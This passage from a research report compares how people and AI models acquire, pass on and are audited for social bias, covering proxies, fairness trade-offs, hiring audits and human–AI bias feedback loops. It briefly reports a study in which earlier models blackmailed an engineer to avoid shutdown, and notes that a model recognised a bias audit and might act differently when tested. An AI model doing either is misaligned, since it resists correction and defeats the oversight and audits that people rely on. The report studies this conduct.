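Recent evidence on models favours teaching principles, although it concerns their general conduct rather than social bias. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had misbehaved, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on cases like the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though those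 dilemmas were very different from the ones in the test. Training on documents that explained how the model should act, and why, also helped.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training a model on such documents between pretraining and post-training. Two models trained on different documents could have different values after identical post-training. The study also concerned general conduct.

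The experiments with people measured a racial preference minutes after a short exercise, whereas those with models measured whether training carried over to new situations. Their results therefore don't establish that principles work on models and strategies work on people. A model could also learn not to blackmail anyone and still recommend Ben for the management workshop. The obvious next experiment is to teach a model why stereotyping is unfair, without showing it any bias tests, and see whether its hiring decisions change.

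### The Proxy Problem

All these remedies face what Johnson calls the Proxy Problem. In her computer-skills example, the program used people's ages. If the programmer hides age, the program can instead use people's trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65 at the time. The program then has no information about age but still labels mostly older people as bad with computers. Johnson also describes a third colleague of Jan's, who never thinks about her age but knows that she trusts Fox News and concludes that she will need help with Zoom.

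Blocking the proxy as well may reduce accuracy. Suppose there are 100 older people, of whom 60 are bad with computers, and 100 younger people, of whom 20 are. Eighty of the older people trust the channel, and 20 of the younger ones do. Within each age group, trust has nothing to do with skill. A program that always makes the likeliest guess would get these results:

| Information used | Correct guesses | Older people labelled bad | Younger people labelled bad |
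|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Trust in the channel | 62% | 80% | 20% |
| Neither | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Hiding age from the program makes it less accurate, and it still labels most older people "bad". Blocking the channel as well makes the program treat everyone alike, but only because it labels everyone "good", so the 80 people who need help don't get it.

In this example, the proxy is useful only because it tracks age, but many real proxies contain other information too. Johnson describes a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and relies on publications. Women write 14–16% of the papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25% of philosophy faculty, so relying on publications puts them at a disadvantage. But if the department ignores publications, it loses a reasonable sign of who does good research. Johnson adds that "accuracy" isn't neutral here,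 because past inequality has shaped what counts as a successful career.

One limit on reducing bias is mathematical, so it applies to a judge who estimates risk as much as to a program. Johnson cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues about scores that estimate a probability, such as the chance that someone is bad with computers. We might want these scores to meet three conditions. First, in each age group, 60% of the people who score 60% should be bad with computers, and likewise for other scores. Second, people who are bad with computers should have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same should be true of people who are good with computers. When the groups have different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no set of scores can meet all three conditions. Suppose 60% of older people and 20% of younger people are bad with computers. Giving everyone their group's rate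 as a score meets the first condition, but the older people who are bad with computers then average 60% and the younger ones 20%, which fails the second.

In practice, the Proxy Problem affects people and programs differently. A company can withhold applicants' ages from a program, but an interviewer can't avoid seeing that Jan is elderly. But a program can combine many weak clues that a person would never notice. Amazon developed a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon says it never used the tool. There is less evidence that people switch proxies in this way, since Jan's third colleague is a hypothetical example.

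People can also avoid the trade-off by finding out more. The colleague could ask Jan whether she has used Zoom before, and the department could read the applicants' papers. A program can use better information only if someone supplies it. If a short skills test correctly classified 90% of people in each age group, a program that used the test alone would be more accurate than the one that used age.

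Developers can also keep the sensitive attribute and use it to offset the proxy. Johnson agrees that ignoring race or gender may be the wrong approach. A developer can calculate the adjustment and apply it to every case, whereas a manager told to make allowances has to guess how large they should be.

### Auditing a model and blaming a person

To test whether a model discriminates against women, a developer can give it thousands of résumés twice each, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. If the model shortlists 10% of men and 9% of women, the developer would need about 13,500 résumés for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two separate groups. A model can read each résumé with no memory of the others, whereas a manager would need months and would soon notice the repetition.

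Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem in their hiring study by spreading the résumés across many employers. They sent fewer than four per advertisement, which was enough to show discrimination across employers as a whole but far too few to identify which employers discriminated.

Audits of models can fail too. When Lee and Lai gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a version of the IAT, the model often identified the test in its reasoning, and a model that recognises an audit might treat real applicants differently. Outsiders often can't run an audit because companies keep their programs secret. But a developer who finds a bias can retrain the model, run the same résumés through it again, and replace every copy in use. The second audit should include groups that the correction wasn't meant to help, since it may have made them worse off.

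We can ask a manager to justify a decision, and dismiss or sue her if she discriminated. When a model discriminates, we have to hold the people who built it or chose to use it responsible, and the public may be less inclined to insist on that. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because the first stage of screening systematically gave women lower ratings. Half the participants read that an algorithm had done the screening, and half that a human resources specialist had.

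On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the person. The difference was not significant in an initial sample of 240 people, so the researchers recruited more, for a total of about 800. Five further studies, including one with 1,503 people in the UK, found the same effect for race, age or gender.

Participants were less outraged by the algorithm because they thought it less motivated by prejudice than a person (59 against 75 on the same scale). Once the analysis accounted for this, outrage did not differ significantly between the two. The participants' reasoning is understandable, since a program that marks women down presumably doesn't dislike them, but a rejected applicant loses the same job either way.

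Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, and gave it less credit when an algorithm had reduced inequality. These were opinions about a fictional company, whereas real courts apply the law and hear evidence. But if the public reacts the same way to real cases, companies will be under less pressure to correct a biased model than a biased manager, even though the model is easier to test and retrain.

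## People and models learning bias from each other

So far, this report has treated people and models as separate learners that draw on the same culture. That was fair in 2017, when Caliskan and colleagues published their tests of word embeddings. People had written nearly all the text used to train the embeddings, and few people had read much text written by a language model.

Treating people and models as separate learners is less accurate now. Guilbeault and colleagues cite a figure of more than 400 million weekly ChatGPT users by early 2025. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) cites an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images in circulation online. If people pick up biases from this material, and later models learn from the output of both people and models, the two are no longer learning separately.

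### Errors that outlast the advice

Some of the clearest evidence that people can learn a bias from a machine comes from a task unrelated to social groups. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed participants squares filled with dark and light cells and asked them to imagine that these were tissue samples. For half the participants, mostly dark cells meant that the patient had a fictitious disease, and for the other half, mostly light cells did. Some participants also saw a label from a supposed AI system, which was right about 50 of the 60 samples but wrong about all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light.

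In the second of three experiments, with 199 participants, those with the AI's help misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. The people who had used the AI still got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for the others. Some of the new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. On these, the people who had used the AI chose the answer that matched its earlier error 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the others.

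The participants knew the rule and had practised it, and 58% of those who had the AI's help said they had noticed its mistakes. Doing the task alone first didn't protect people either. In the third experiment, one group's error rate on the 40/60 samples rose from 7% to 37% when the AI's labels appeared.

The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so these experiments can't show whether the bias would last until the next day. Vicente and Matute suggest that people who had stopped looking closely at the samples may have needed time to start again. That could explain the errors on the 40/60 samples, but not the bias on the evenly split ones, where a closer look wouldn't have revealed an answer.

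Warnings about AI error help to some extent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students did the same task after reading that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. With the AI present, students told about the 20% that were wrong misclassified 13% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 20% for those told about the 80% that were correct and 29% for those told nothing. The difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant only in the second half of this phase. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 7%, 13% and 19% in the same order, and the differences were not significant. The students told nothing about accuracy later gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when it was really 17%), even though they had followed its errors most often.

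### Learning from a machine and from other people

People also pick up biases from one another. To test whether a machine has a stronger effect, Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

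Another 50 people then judged the faces. Before they started working with the program, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. On each trial with the program, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. By the last block of these trials, 61% of their first answers were "more sad".

In a parallel chain, people replaced the program. After studying the first group's answers, they answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. The people who then saw these answers did not become significantly more biased.

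The program amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Always giving the more common answer got the most right, as it did with the blurred photographs of cooks.

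The two chains don't give a like-for-like comparison, because the last group saw a bias of 65% from the program but only 55% from people. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups with misleading labels:

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 61% | 33% |
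| Program | Person | 55% | 17% |
| People | Program | 55% | 32% |
| People | Person | No reliable rise | 11% |

When people decided whether to change an answer, the source's label mattered most. Both the label and the real source affected how biased people's first answers became over time.

The label may matter less when the topic is gender. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), which used statements from Google's autocomplete, found that telling people a statement came from AI had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it. One possible reason is that judging faces has a right answer, which a machine might be better at finding, whereas most people already have opinions about gender. The two tasks are too different to show whether this explanation is correct.

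Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Participants who were then shown some of the generated pictures, for 1.5 seconds at a time, went from choosing the white man 32% of the time to 38%. Among those shown abstract patterns, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

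This is closer to social bias than sad faces are, but the participants knew that the pictures were meant to show financial managers. Some may have treated them as information about the job, or guessed what the researchers expected. The experiment also didn't test whether the change lasted.

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In a task about moving dots, an accurate program increased people's accuracy as much as a biased program increased their bias. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, which suggests they may not notice when they are learning a bias.

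### Following biased advice about applicants

Hiring is a more realistic test because companies already use software to screen applicants. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people online in the United States and got usable data from 528. The participants were not professional recruiters. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

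The AI recommendations were simulated. In the moderate conditions, their bias matched the average bias of three real language models that had ranked such résumés, or reversed it. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations favouring white applicants | Participants choosing mostly white applicants |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| 0% | 9% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
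| 100% | 90% |

People followed the AI's recommendations closely, whether it favored white or non-white applicants. Even people who rated the advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white applicants for these jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

Because the four applicants were about equally good, the advice worked as a tie-breaker. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI that recommended a weaker applicant over a stronger one. Participants were also never tested without the AI after using it, so the experiment shows that they complied with its bias but not whether they learned it. The harm to an applicant who misses an interview is the same either way, but the distinction matters for the comparison because only a learned bias would show up later on an IAT.

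Participants who took an implicit association test about race and status before choosing applicants were 13% more likely to favour Black applicants for high-status jobs than those who took it afterwards. The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training.

The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks significantly changed how race and job status together affected people's choices, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues also report that the order had no significant effect on how closely people followed the AI. Taking the IAT may have made people think about stereotypes without making them more sceptical of the AI's recommendations.

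Many rules on AI in hiring rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that this safeguard falls short. Its experiment supports that claim when applicants are hard to choose between, which is also when a reviewer has the least reason to object.

### Younger women and older men

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same age bias in online media, in people and in a chat model. They measured nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Some of the collections record people's true ages, and these show that the age gap between women and men isn't only a matter of how old they look to viewers. On IMDb, for example, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones.

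To see whether such images affect beliefs, they ran an experiment with 459 Americans. Some searched Google for images of occupations, uploaded one for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. Others searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving their estimates. In the second group, people already guessed a lower age, by 2.15 years, for jobs they thought of as female. Among those who had searched for occupations, the gap between jobs for which they uploaded a woman and jobs for which they uploaded a man was 0.84 years wider. (An earlier experiment by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had found a similar strengthening of the link between occupations and gender.)

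The researchers randomly assigned the type of search, but participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who already imagined young women in a job may have been more likely to pick a picture of one. The estimate of an extra 0.84 years is therefore less reliable than if the researchers had assigned the pictures too.

They also examined résumés that ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, in June 2024) wrote for applicants with male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés out of 100, older applicants did better, and men gained about 0.04 points more than women for each extra year of age, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. However, young women scored higher than young men.

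A one-point difference would matter only when applicants' scores are close. But a recruiter who reads many such résumés might also come to expect women to be less experienced. The audit didn't test this, because it measured only the résumés the model wrote and the scores it gave.

### Three turns of a loop

Suppose 60% of the managers in a body of text are men, and people believe that 60% of managers are men. In the output of a model trained on the text, 70% of managers are men. This 10-point increase is similar to the one Thaler and colleagues found in OLMo 7B before post-training. People who read the output then move their estimate a tenth of the way towards the model's figure, from 60% to 61%. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, people moved about a ninth of the way.

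Now suppose that people and the model each write half of the next body of text. It will contain (61 + 70) / 2 = 65.5% men. If every later model adds another 10 points, this is what happens:

| Round | Men in the text | Men in the model's output | Readers' belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 61% |
| 2 | 65.5% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 69% | 79% | 64.1% |

Most of the growth comes from models learning from other models' text. If developers trained each model only on what people wrote, the figure would reach just 62% in the third round. A loop could therefore make models much more biased while people changed only slightly.

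The loop can also run the other way. If the first model wrote about equal numbers of men and women, readers would move from 60% to 59%, and the next text would contain 54.5% men. This is realistic, since all ten models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote about fewer men than the labour statistics would suggest. People also have other sources of information, so someone who works with managers every day may move less than a tenth of the way towards what a model writes.

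Researchers have good evidence for only part of this loop. Retraining experiments show that training text causes bias in models, and several models have shown stronger associations than the text they were trained on. The experiments in this section show that model output can shift people's judgements, at least for a few minutes. But Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second program on the judgements of the people who had learned from the first.

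None of these experiments tested whether people go on to write differently. The share of machine-written text in future training data is also an assumption here. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that text from language models is becoming a basis for passing on knowledge. Their claim is plausible given how many people use the models, but it doesn't establish how much of that text later models learn from, and developers may filter some of it out.

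### Agreement without a shared human source

Even if bias passes only from models to people, it complicates comparisons between them. Suppose people start with no bias on ten topics, while a model has picked up a different bias on each by accident. If people then move a tenth of the way towards the model on every topic, their biases will be a tenth as strong as the model's but perfectly correlated with them. A researcher who found that correlation might conclude that both had learned from the same human culture, when people had in fact learned their biases from the model.

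Chat assistants can't explain why the 2017 embeddings agree with IAT results from the same period, because the web text behind the embeddings and the IAT results both date from before assistants were widespread. In a comparison made in late 2026, agreement could mean that people and models both learned from human writing, that people learned from models, or that both learned from text written by earlier models. Once much of the text they learn from is machine-written, agreement alone is no longer evidence of a shared human source. Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence if one has learned from the other's output.

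Researchers can still separate these explanations. They can train models on text from before chat assistants and compare the models' biases with IAT results from the same years. They can also look for biases in models that don't appear in older human writing. If people began to picture more female carpenters after reading stories by a model that over-represents women, the change probably wouldn't come from older text, but it could come from real changes in the workforce. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read either the model's stories or human ones for several months, then test their associations well after they had stopped.
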